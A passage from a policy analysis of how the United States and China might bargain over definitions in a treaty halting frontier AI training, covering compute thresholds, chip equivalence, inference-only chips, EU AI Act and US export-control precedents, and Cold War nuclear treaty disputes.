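The main limit is far below the computing power that leading companies already use to train models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, and neither was the strongest model of its time. MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars. Leading developers in both countries passed the limit before anyone drafted the agreement, so which country passed it first would not matter. The countries would bargain over what each could keep and what each could still do.

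Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". It would cap the size of training runs. A company with 1,000 chips could complete the largest permitted run in about 12 days, and a company with 100,000 chips would not be allowed a bigger one, so American companies would lose most of the benefit of having more chips for training.

Grandfathering, which exempts existing models from the limits, helps the United States instead. The best models at signing would almost certainly be American. Their owners could keep selling access to them, and no Chinese company could lawfully train an equal one. That gap would last as long as the agreement, possibly decades. A country with no large model of its own would be worse off than China, since it could use other countries' models but never train a comparable one.

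The effect of exempting models that existed before the agreement would depend heavily on how it defined "existed." If the exemption covered any model whose training had ended by the signing date, American companies could keep the finished models they had not yet released. If it covered only models on sale by then, American companies would lose those models, while Chinese companies, which hold back less, would lose little.

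The monitoring threshold applies to much smaller developers. By MIRI's cost estimate, a run of 10²² FLOP would cost around 10,000 dollars, which a university department could afford. The draft treaty on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would require such a developer to hand over all its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American companies that rely on trade secrets would probably mind this more than Chinese companies that publish their models. Under the draft, a project is approved if the inspection agency doesn't answer within 30 days, but the agency can extend this period repeatedly, so a state with influence over the agency's staff could delay a rival's projects.

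The treaty's Executive Council could also approve exemptions by a two-thirds vote, for instance for self-driving vehicles or medical technology. Scher and colleagues propose that the council start with only the United States and China as members. Both would then have to approve any exemption, so each could block one that mainly helped the other.

None of these limits covers the computing power a model uses to answer questions. With 16 times as much computing power, American companies could run far more copies of an old model, or let each copy work on a problem for much longer.

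### What goes into the count

Developers now train a model in several stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and software rewards successful attempts. Developers also use existing models to generate synthetic data, which are artificial training examples for the new model.

Suppose a treaty prohibits training above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ on pretraining, 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating synthetic data. These figures are invented, but a dispute over them could easily arise:

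| What the treaty counts | Total FLOP | Result under a limit of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 × 10²⁵ | Passes |
| Pretraining and synthetic data | 8 × 10²⁵ | Passes |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10²⁵ | Passes |
| All three | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Breaks the limit |

A delegation could defend any of these rows. MIRI says researchers understand the link between FLOP and ability fairly well for pretraining but much less well for later stages, which is a technical reason to count only pretraining. Doing so would also favor the United States. American companies use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. That share describes whole companies, not single runs, but if only pretraining counted, a developer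 that divided a run evenly between pretraining and later stages could use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the apparent limit, and comply.

Counting all computation, including the computation used to generate synthetic data, would suit Beijing better. A Chinese developer that trains on an American model's answers does not use its own chips to produce them. If the developer in the example had obtained its synthetic data this way, its own total would be 9 × 10²⁵ and it would stay under the limit, with the same data and the same finished model. To prevent this, a treaty would have to make the developer's total include computation that somebody else carried out, perhaps in another country and against the model owner's rules.

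The European Union has already had to write rules for counting training compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must count pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so the example run would exceed 10²⁶ in Europe. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. If a halt treaty copied that rule, one company could pretrain a model just below the limit and a partner could refine it under a separate count. MIRI's limit on post-training would mostly prevent this, because it applies to refining any model.

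Even with an agreed list of stages, someone has to estimate the number of operations. The Commission's guidelines allow two approaches, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. An inspector who could not see the model would have to use the hardware approach. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second when it works with eight-bit numbers. In 100 days, 10,000 of these chips could perform at most 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they ran at half their top speed, the run would total 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the limit, but at 60 percent it would total 1.04 × 10²⁶, which is over it.

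The number of operations also depends on numerical precision. An H100 does about half as many operations a second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, which are less exact. The same chips running for the same 100 days could therefore be well under the limit or close to it, and an inspector would need the developer's records to tell which.

### Getting more from each FLOP

Suppose developer A needs 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to build a model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Developer B's methods are three times as efficient, so it needs only 5 × 10²⁵. A limit of 10²⁶ stops A from building the model but lets B build it legally. B could then use the full 10²⁶ to build a model that A would need 3 × 10²⁶ to match.

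An advantage of this size is plausible. MIRI cites an estimate that the number of FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year, and says recent data suggest a faster decline. B's lead would therefore equal a year or less of ordinary progress in methods.

It is unclear whether Chinese developers use computing power more efficiently than American ones. They have had to make do with fewer chips, and 80,000 Hours credits DeepSeek with a breakthrough in getting more out of limited hardware. But ChinaTalk's article questions whether Chinese laboratories are more efficient overall. Laboratories with more chips can run more experiments to find better methods, and American companies also adopt Chinese inventions. Epoch AI describes how methods spread when researchers gossip, change jobs or work out a rival's technique from public information. An efficiency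 lead that disappears within months would give a country little advantage in a negotiation, though it might last longer if governments treated methods as state secrets.

If one side did have a lasting advantage in efficiency, it would want only a FLOP limit, while the other would want to add a capability test. That could reverse the preferences described earlier. A Chinese delegation confident in its engineers could accept a low collective limit and expect them to build more capable models under it than American companies would.

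Efficiency gains also weaken a fixed limit for everyone. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one or two years after it wrote. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then match one that had previously needed 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper figure exceeds the FLOP used to train either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b. MIRI would respond by restricting research into better algorithms. Developers of monitored runs would probably have to use a "whitelist" of methods that existed before the agreement.

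That list would start another dispute over grandfathering. American companies keep many of their best methods secret, and to use one in a monitored run, they would have to show it to inspectors to prove that it existed at signing. If the list included only published methods, these companies would lose the use of their secret ones, while a company that had published everything would lose nothing. A later section on revision rules covers how quickly negotiators should lower a limit as methods improve.

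### Counting chips

MIRI's agreement also prohibits large groups of chips outside monitored facilities. The limit is 16 "H100-equivalents," worth about $500,000 in 2025. Negotiators would have to decide what makes two chips equivalent.

American companies have sold both Nvidia's H200 and its H20 chips to China. The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But by Nvidia's specifications, it exchanges data with its memory only about 1.2 times as fast, and memory speed matters a great deal when a model answers questions. If a treaty allowed a company the equivalent of 16 H200s, the company could have around 100 H20s under a rule based on processing power, but only 19 under a rule based on memory speed. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, so Beijing would prefer the rule based on processing power.

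The number format used to measure chips can also change how they compare. Suppose chips P and Q do the same number of 16-bit operations a second, but P runs twice as fast with eight-bit numbers and Q does not. A treaty that measured chips in 16-bit arithmetic would treat them as equal, while one that used eight-bit arithmetic would let a company own twice as many Q chips as P chips. The country that made Q would ask for the eight-bit rule, and could correctly point out that developers increasingly train in eight-bit.

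The size of a permitted cluster is a compromise between safety and what inspectors can find. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but acknowledges that inspectors probably could not reliably detect so few. A treaty would also have to say when two groups of chips count as one cluster. If a government linked 100 buildings with 16 chips in each, the chips could in theory do the same work in about a week, though the links would slow them down in practice. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that untracked hardware would make this kind of distributed training a greater problem.

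According to the same paper, new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that this is because production depends on a few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. The paper concludes that governments could halt all production in the worst case, and that nobody today could build a secret factory capable of producing frontier AI chips.

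A treaty might begin by halting new chip production, which is easier to monitor, and leave existing stocks alone. This could favor China, even though the United States has far more chips. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, so its lead in production is larger than the 16-fold lead in what the top laboratories can use. Suppose American laboratories have 16 units of computing power and Chinese ones have 1, and in the next year they add 25 units and 0.5 units respectively. The American lead would grow from 16-fold to 27-fold, whereas a halt in production would keep it at 16-fold.

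That calculation assumes that each country uses only the chips it makes, but China also buys chips from abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that current US policy could let Chinese buyers purchase nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make this year. A production halt would also end those sales. Beijing could not judge whether a halt would help it without estimating how many chips it could otherwise buy.

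Estimates of existing computing power depend on what they count. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States has five times as much as China, but that figure covers whole countries, including chips used by companies outside AI. The 16-fold estimate compares leading laboratories. A state that wanted national quotas based on existing stocks would have a reason to dispute these figures before negotiating the limit.

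Exempting old chips would also favor a country with a large stock of them at signing, which could keep using them for training for years after chip production stopped. IFP found that companies use a generation of AI chips for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, although newer chips were on sale.

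### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause," which would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models but allow chips that can only run existing ones. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarized it in a Project Syndicate article that newspapers in several countries carried. In the Spanish version, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, they argue that such a pause could last a decade or more. In the English version in Mint, they say that factories would first increase production of these "inference-only" chips, and governments would then phase out older chips.

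In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday explained that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training requires. Designers could also make a chip that runs only approved models, and companies already make some chips with a particular model built into the circuits.

The plan depends on the definition of "inference-only," which is hard to pin down. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says that companies use chips optimized for inference to generate synthetic data and to do reinforcement learning, both of which are part of training. Under a loose definition, a chip such as the H20 would qualify, and a developer could keep improving its models on it. Under a strict definition, only chips with a fixed, approved model would qualify, and hardly anyone makes those in quantity today.

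China might gain from the loose definition. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that China is much stronger in inference than in pretraining, partly because its computing systems are better suited to it. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that DeepSeek optimized its V4 model for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that US officials say the company trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips. A Chinese delegation could cite DeepSeek's use of Ascend for inference as evidence that Ascend is an inference chip, and ask to keep making it. An American delegation would answer that a chip can be capable of training even if its owners prefer to train on better ones. Both arguments have merit, and an agreed engineering test of what the chip can do would have to settle the dispute.

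The United States would also have domestic interests in a loose definition. *Did The Race Stop Being About Intelligence?*, by alignmentmyth, relays press reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu are designing their own inference chips, and notes that OpenAI has unveiled one. None of these companies would want a treaty that outlawed its new chip.

Under the strict definition, negotiators would argue over which models to build into the chips. If they approved the best available models, most would be American, and Chinese data centers would have to run foreign models or weaker domestic ones. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of frontier models could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. They also call for a comprehensive census of existing chips, because countries might not sustain the pause without one.

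The older chips would stay in use until the new ones arrived, and inspectors would check that nobody used them for training. A country with a large stock would gain from a long transition, because it could run more models in the meantime and would have more hardware if the agreement broke down. William Fithian, a statistician and co-author of the paper, told Nautilus that OpenAI alone has more hardware than all of China. If he is right, inspectors would have much more hardware to monitor in the United States, and the Chinese government would have far less available if it planned to cheat.

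The hardest term for Beijing would probably be the halt in chip production. China has spent years trying to build an independent chip industry, and Fithian thinks it has come closer than anyone else but is still far from succeeding. Under the pause, it would have to stop trying to make training chips while its rivals' allies controlled the key machines. The researchers studied only the case in which both governments want to pause and each can verify that the other is doing so.

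*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) suggests using chips that normally run AI at full speed and slow down only when necessary. A treaty based on such chips would not need to sort them into training and inference types, but the parties would have to agree on who could slow them down, and when.

### Europe's 10²⁵

The best-documented dispute over rules based on training compute took place in the European Union. During the final negotiations on its AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models, the large general models on which companies build products. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they wanted a code of conduct instead of rules in the law itself. The paper called this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct," according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France,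 Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), which drew on Reuters. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that the three governments did not want penalties at first.

The AI companies Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had a clear interest in the outcome. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral, campaigned against strict rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing wrote in *AI Act at risk* (2023) that the three governments had changed course under pressure from their domestic AI companies. The European Commission then proposed a compromise that kept stricter duties for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall.

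France, Germany and Italy publicly opposed a threshold that would have covered mostly American companies and spared smaller European ones. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, an earlier proposal would have made the code of conduct binding only for large providers. The three governments objected that customers might then trust smaller European providers less, and asked for the same code for everyone. They may have cared more about avoiding binding law altogether than about who else it covered.

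The final law nevertheless presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of such models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. When the negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, the Commission said that the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Mistral's published models were much smaller.

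The open-source exemption also suited Mistral, which had made its name by publishing model weights. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the law's transparency duties if they meet the license conditions, do not charge money and publish the model's details. They lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. A company that published its models could therefore have lighter duties below 10²⁵ FLOP than one that kept them closed.

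This record shows that companies influenced their governments and that the governments weakened the rules for foundation models, but not that a company chose the threshold. The press accounts of the joint paper describe a dispute over whether to have binding rules and don't mention FLOP. A regulator worried about the most powerful systems might also have picked a threshold just below the largest models of the day without any lobbying.

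The EU's FLOP threshold is also somewhat flexible. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* explains that the law defines systemic risk by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest, and the Commission can designate a model below it. A similar clause in a halt treaty would make the threshold harder to exploit, but it would give a great deal of power to whoever made the designations.

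There is better evidence about a smaller figure, the European Commission's threshold for which models count as general-purpose at all. Its 2025 consultation draft suggested 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). After a month of public consultation, the Commission raised the figure tenfold to 10²³. It explained in a footnote that the examples below 10²³ were research models by universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models that the law should cover. This explanation is plausible, does not single out any country's companies, and is fuller than most treaties give for changing a number.

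The European Union's guidelines also limit the definition to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to model weather or physical systems does not qualify. A similar rule in a halt treaty might exempt models that control factory robots or drones. This would favor a country that had invested heavily in robotics, and its government could cite the European Union's guidelines to defend the exemption.

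European companies had much less at stake than parties to a halt would have. The AI Act does not require anyone to stop training, and its maximum fine is 3 percent of global annual turnover or 15 million euros, according to PPC Land. Companies that lobbied this hard over paperwork and fines would probably lobby harder over a rule that could close their main line of business.

### American limits on chips and supercomputers

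The United States has restricted exports of powerful computers since the Cold War, so its officials have long experience defining "powerful" with a number. In 2006 they adopted a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance. This was the number of 64-bit operations a computer could perform per second, multiplied by 0.9 if the machine used vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, or by 0.3 if it did not. With a top speed of 10 trillion operations per second, a vector machine scored 9 and a non-vector machine scored 3. A manufacturer could export a non-vector machine three times as fast as a vector machine before needing the same license.

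The weights had a technical basis, since vector machines came closer to their top speed on many scientific problems. They also suited most American manufacturers, which built supercomputers from large numbers of ordinary processors. The best-known maker of vector machines was Japan's NEC, though the American company Cray made them too. This pattern alone does not prove a commercial motive. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, used the same formula, so other governments, including Japan's, could accept it.

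In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to control exports of AI chips. The Biden administration believed that advanced chips "would drive progress in artificial intelligence," according to the historian Chris Miller, whom Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* quotes. The rule required a license only for chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, measured as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

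Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 on performance and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks the company offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. Both were legal to sell to China. Slower connections between chips make it harder to train a model across thousands of them, but engineers can partly work around that, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

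In October 2023, the department closed the gap by dropping the data-exchange measure and keeping the performance limit of 4,800. It also limited performance density, which is performance divided by chip area, to prevent companies from combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had fast memory but scored about 2,400 on performance, below the limit. That limit measured what had mattered most for training in 2022. According to IFP's article on the H20, officials wrote the controls when inference was a small part of frontier AI development.

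Washington's policy then changed repeatedly. A 2025 framework sought to preserve the United States' lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips worldwide, but a later administration rescinded it, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales and then allowed them to resume, Phenomenal World (2025) recounts. In January 2026 the administration approved the H200, which has nine times the processing power that the export thresholds permit. Chinese companies bought over a million Nvidia graphics cards this year that fall just under the limits, 80,000 Hours reports. Because the limits apply to each chip, a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

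The United States imposed these rules on China to hold it back, and China had no say in the wording. They are therefore weak evidence that a state could get a self-serving limit into a treaty that its rival had to sign. They are much better evidence of what companies do once a limit exists. Nvidia designed its products around its own government's limit, against that government's wishes. Under a treaty, a chipmaker might have its government's support in looking for a gap, because a gap that helped the company would also help the country.

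A treaty limit would also be harder to correct. The Commerce Department took a year to close the gap that allowed sales of the A800, even though it could act alone. Under a treaty, China and the United States would both have to agree to the correction, including the country whose companies were benefiting from the gap.

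## How did states fight over definitions in nuclear treaties?

American and Soviet diplomats argued over treaty definitions for most of the Cold War. In early 1963 the two governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington asked for seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left underground tests legal.

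Six later disputes were about a cut-off date, a measurement, a numerical limit or a category of weapon. Negotiators defining an AI halt threshold would have to settle similar questions.

### The cut-off date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets different rules for two groups of members. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from handing over nuclear weapons or helping other states make them (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections of their nuclear material.

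The drafters separated the groups by date, defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967 (English text in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had first tested in October 1964. The date had already passed when Washington and Moscow included it in the identical drafts they presented in August 1967, so no state could rush a test to qualify.

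The definition admitted communist China, which was on bad terms with both superpowers, and excluded West Germany, Japan and Italy, all American allies with advanced industries. It therefore did not simply reward the drafters' friends. It also relied on an event that other countries could detect, whereas a rule based on possession would have required proof of which weapons each state held.

India objected most persistently. It had lost a border war to China in 1962 and had its own nuclear program. Its diplomats argued that the treaty stopped weapons from spreading to new states but let the five nuclear powers keep enlarging their arsenals, and that it barred all other states from conducting even peaceful nuclear explosions. India abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty, and never signed it. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful.

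After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the UN Security Council said that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" that year. Changing the treaty's cutoff date for that status would require an amendment, which any of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states can block.

The exact date made no difference to the list. Nobody outside the five exploded a device until 1974, so the drafters could have picked any day from late 1964 onward and admitted the same states. With AI, the month could matter a great deal. Suppose an agreement let a state keep any model that had reached a certain capability before the cut-off, and barred everyone else from reaching it. American developers are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average, so a date within that gap would let the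 United States keep its models and exclude China, as the nuclear treaty's date excluded India. A date in the future would give China a reason to reach the capability before the cut-off.

### Measuring 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, and the United States tested several larger warheads in the months before. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for non-military explosions, but neither treaty came into force until 1990, according to the Nuclear Museum.

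The two governments agreed on the number but could not agree on how to tell from abroad whether a test had exceeded it. Seismologists recorded the shock waves, calculated a magnitude and converted that into a yield. The conversion depends on the rock. Hot rock deep under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of the shock, while the older, colder rock under the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries it well. Seismologists eventually fitted a separate formula for each site, in which Y is the yield in kilotons:

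Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

A 150-kiloton test has a seismic magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who put the Soviet magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 465 kilotons and wrongly conclude that Moscow had tested at about three times the 150-kiloton limit.

American analysts knew they had to correct for geology but disagreed about how much. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation." The administration opposed a complete test ban, which gave its officials a reason to prefer a small correction, but this does not prove that it influenced them, because specialists were still arguing about the science. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

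The treaty's protocol already offered a way to settle the question, by requiring each side to hand over geological data and the true yields of a few past tests so that the other could calibrate its instruments. But the exchange would take place only on ratification, and the US Senate had not ratified the treaty, partly because of doubts about verification. The two governments broke the deadlock in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiments, in which each side's specialists could assess the other's methods of measuring yield. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of these experiments with bringing about ratification in December 1990.

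An AI benchmark would serve the same purpose as the seismometer, and states could just as easily dispute how to convert a score into a level of danger. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, came much closer to the best American model on CAISI's public software test than on its secret one. If negotiators used American models to decide what a public score means, they could overstate what a Chinese model can do, much as the Nevada formula overstated Soviet yields. That error would benefit the United States under a national halt.

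Joint testing would help with AI too, since each government could run its tests on the other's models. But the seismologists were all estimating the same physical quantity, which engineers could measure directly with a cable in the ground near the explosion. No instrument gives the true value of a model's "offensive cyber capability," so governments would have nothing to calibrate a benchmark against.

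### From 1.8 kilograms to zero

Negotiations on a ban on all nuclear tests began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the five nuclear powers met privately to agree on "activities not prohibited," meaning small tests that they could continue under a treaty they called comprehensive. Each had a different idea of small:

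| State | Yield it wanted to permit | Its interest |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms | Checking that a warhead would not explode in an accident |
| United Kingdom | About 45 kilograms | Safety and reliability of its warheads |
| Russia | Up to 10 tons | Continued low-yield experiments |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | Reliability, until it could simulate tests well enough by computer |
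| China | Officially none, though perhaps 500 tons if the others insisted on a threshold | Keeping "peaceful" nuclear explosions legal and closing loopholes that helped more advanced rivals |

Other sources broadly confirm these figures. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), by a disarmament research group that followed the talks, matches them for the United States, Russia and France and gives 40 to 50 kilograms for Britain. A 1995 paper on the website of the Federation of American Scientists gives a single range of 10 to 200 tons for the Russian and French proposals, which is lower than UNIDIR's figure for France. The Chinese number is the least certain, because China refused to discuss yields.

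The American figure came from a safety standard. Weapons designers considered a warhead safe if an accident, such as a bullet strike or a fall, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms. Washington therefore described 1.8 kilograms as a margin of error and called its position "zero." The other powers were not persuaded because they believed American technology was good enough to learn a lot about weapon design from explosions that small. France asked for a limit up to about 167,000 times higher.

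The previous section suggested that a developer with more efficient methods would prefer a low limit on computing power, because it could build more under the limit than its rivals could. The same preference appeared in the test-ban talks, where the country that could learn the most from the smallest explosion wanted the lowest limit on yield.

China accused other states of seeking loopholes and asked for a treaty with no ambiguity. It also wanted to exempt nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which other states regarded as a large loophole. Russian scientists supplied Beijing with technical arguments for the exemption while Russian diplomats said they "would not oppose consensus" on the issue. UNIDIR's history catalogs negotiating tactics. One, "quicksand," is to bog a proposal down in questions, objections or demands for definitions. Another is to hide a real objective in a mass of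 technical detail.

The five nuclear powers never agreed on a figure. China would not accept the American version of zero, so the Clinton administration had to choose between a real zero and a much higher limit. After May 1995 the Pentagon pressed for 500 tons. A panel of 14 experts commissioned by the Department of Energy reported that tests below a kiloton would do little to keep the stockpile safe. Meanwhile, French tests in the Pacific were causing public outrage. On August 10 France announced that it would accept a "truly comprehensive" ban. Clinton committed the United States to a "true zero yield" the next day, and Britain followed in September.

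The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion." The same ban applied to every state, but it favored those that had already tested more. The United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests and China about 45, so the Americans had far more data for building computer simulations. Indonesia had proposed banning simulated tests as well, but the nuclear powers opposed it.

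The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not define "nuclear explosion." UNIDIR reports that France, Russia, Britain and the United States at first avoided defining it to keep some ambiguity for low-yield tests. Cochran and Paine (1994) wrote in *Hydronuclear Testing and the Comprehensive Test Ban* that there was no commonly accepted definition of a hydronuclear test, in which a bomb's core releases some nuclear energy but too little to explode "like a bomb."

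The omission later led to disputes. The United States interprets the treaty as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Opponents in the US Senate, which rejected the treaty in October 1999, argued that Russia might not share that interpretation. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing the zero-yield standard, and in 2020 the State Department reported that Russia had conducted experiments that produced a nuclear yield. Russia denied it. Seismic stations cannot detect an energy release equal to a few kilograms of TNT in a strong container, so outsiders cannot easily verify either side's claim. The treaty has still not entered into force.

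An AI agreement could likewise avoid bargaining over numbers by banning an activity completely, such as using AI systems to improve other AI systems. The parties would then argue about what counts as improving. A company could claim that an experiment on a tiny model is basic research, much as weapons laboratories regarded tests with a few kilograms of yield as safety checks.

### The Backfire bomber

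In November 1974 the American and Soviet leaders agreed that each country could have a combined total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. They did not settle whether the limit covered a new Soviet aircraft, the Tupolev-22M, which NATO called Backfire. The Soviet Union was already over the limit, so if Backfires counted, Moscow would have to scrap a launcher or another bomber for each one it built.

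The Soviets described Backfire as a medium-range bomber for use around Europe and Asia. In January 1976 they told Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, that its range was 2,200 to 2,400 kilometers, less than half the 5,500 kilometers that negotiators used as the shortest distance between the continental United States and the Soviet Union. In *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President’s Assistant*, Kissinger noted that the claimed range was close to the 2,500-kilometer limit that Washington proposed for cruise missiles on surface ships. He suggested a trade in a separate five-year deal, under which the Soviet Union would deploy at most 275 Backfires by the end of 1982 and the United States would put cruise missiles on at most 25 surface ships.

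American critics thought the aircraft could do much more. A bomber flies farther at high altitude, at economical speeds, with a light load or with refueling in the air. A Backfire on a one-way mission might reach the United States and land in Cuba. *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, described a long dispute over the aircraft's capabilities, its production rate and whether the Soviets were classifying it properly. American intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves about its range.

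The SALT II treaty, signed in June 1979, named the existing aircraft that counted as heavy bombers. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* lists the B-52 and B-1 for the United States, and Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev bombers for the Soviet Union. Future types would count if they could carry out a heavy bomber's mission in a "similar or superior" manner. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II Text* shows that the parties left the criteria for that judgment to a joint commission, which would agree on them later and apply them case by case.

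Backfire was not on the list. Instead, two days before the signing, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev handed President Jimmy Carter a written statement promising not to extend the aircraft's radius of action so that it could strike the United States, not to give it that ability by in-flight refueling, and not to increase production. The State Department's *U.S. Oral Message to the Soviet Leadership* shows that Washington had insisted on a specific production limit of 30 aircraft a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of these commitments, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979). At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could build almost 200 more Backfires before the treaty expired at the end of 1985, and none would count toward the ceiling.

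Both countries gained from a narrow definition. The treaty also left out American FB-111 bombers and the fighter-bombers that the United States kept in Europe and on aircraft carriers, though these planes could hit Soviet territory. But the omission of Backfire hurt the treaty in Washington. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Edward Rowny, the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, listed it among the American concessions that made him unable to support the agreement. Croker (2012), a study from the time of the ratification debate that the Nautilus Institute later published, described Backfire as one of the treaty opponents' most popular arguments and one of several "gray area" weapons that could perform more than one mission.

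The Senate never ratified SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, but each country said it would comply as long as the other did. The two sides kept the classification in the START treaty, signed in 1991, and the Soviet Union again made a promise outside the main text, to keep no more than 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy.

The dispute over in-flight refueling closely resembles the argument over elicitation. The Backfire bomber's range depended partly on whether it was refueled in flight, just as GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the software around the model. A developer could promise not to connect a model to certain tools, as Moscow promised not to refuel the bomber. Inspectors could look for refueling equipment on an aircraft, but they would have a harder time proving that nobody had connected a model to a tool, especially once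 its developer had published the weights.

### The 500-kilometer floor and the SS-23

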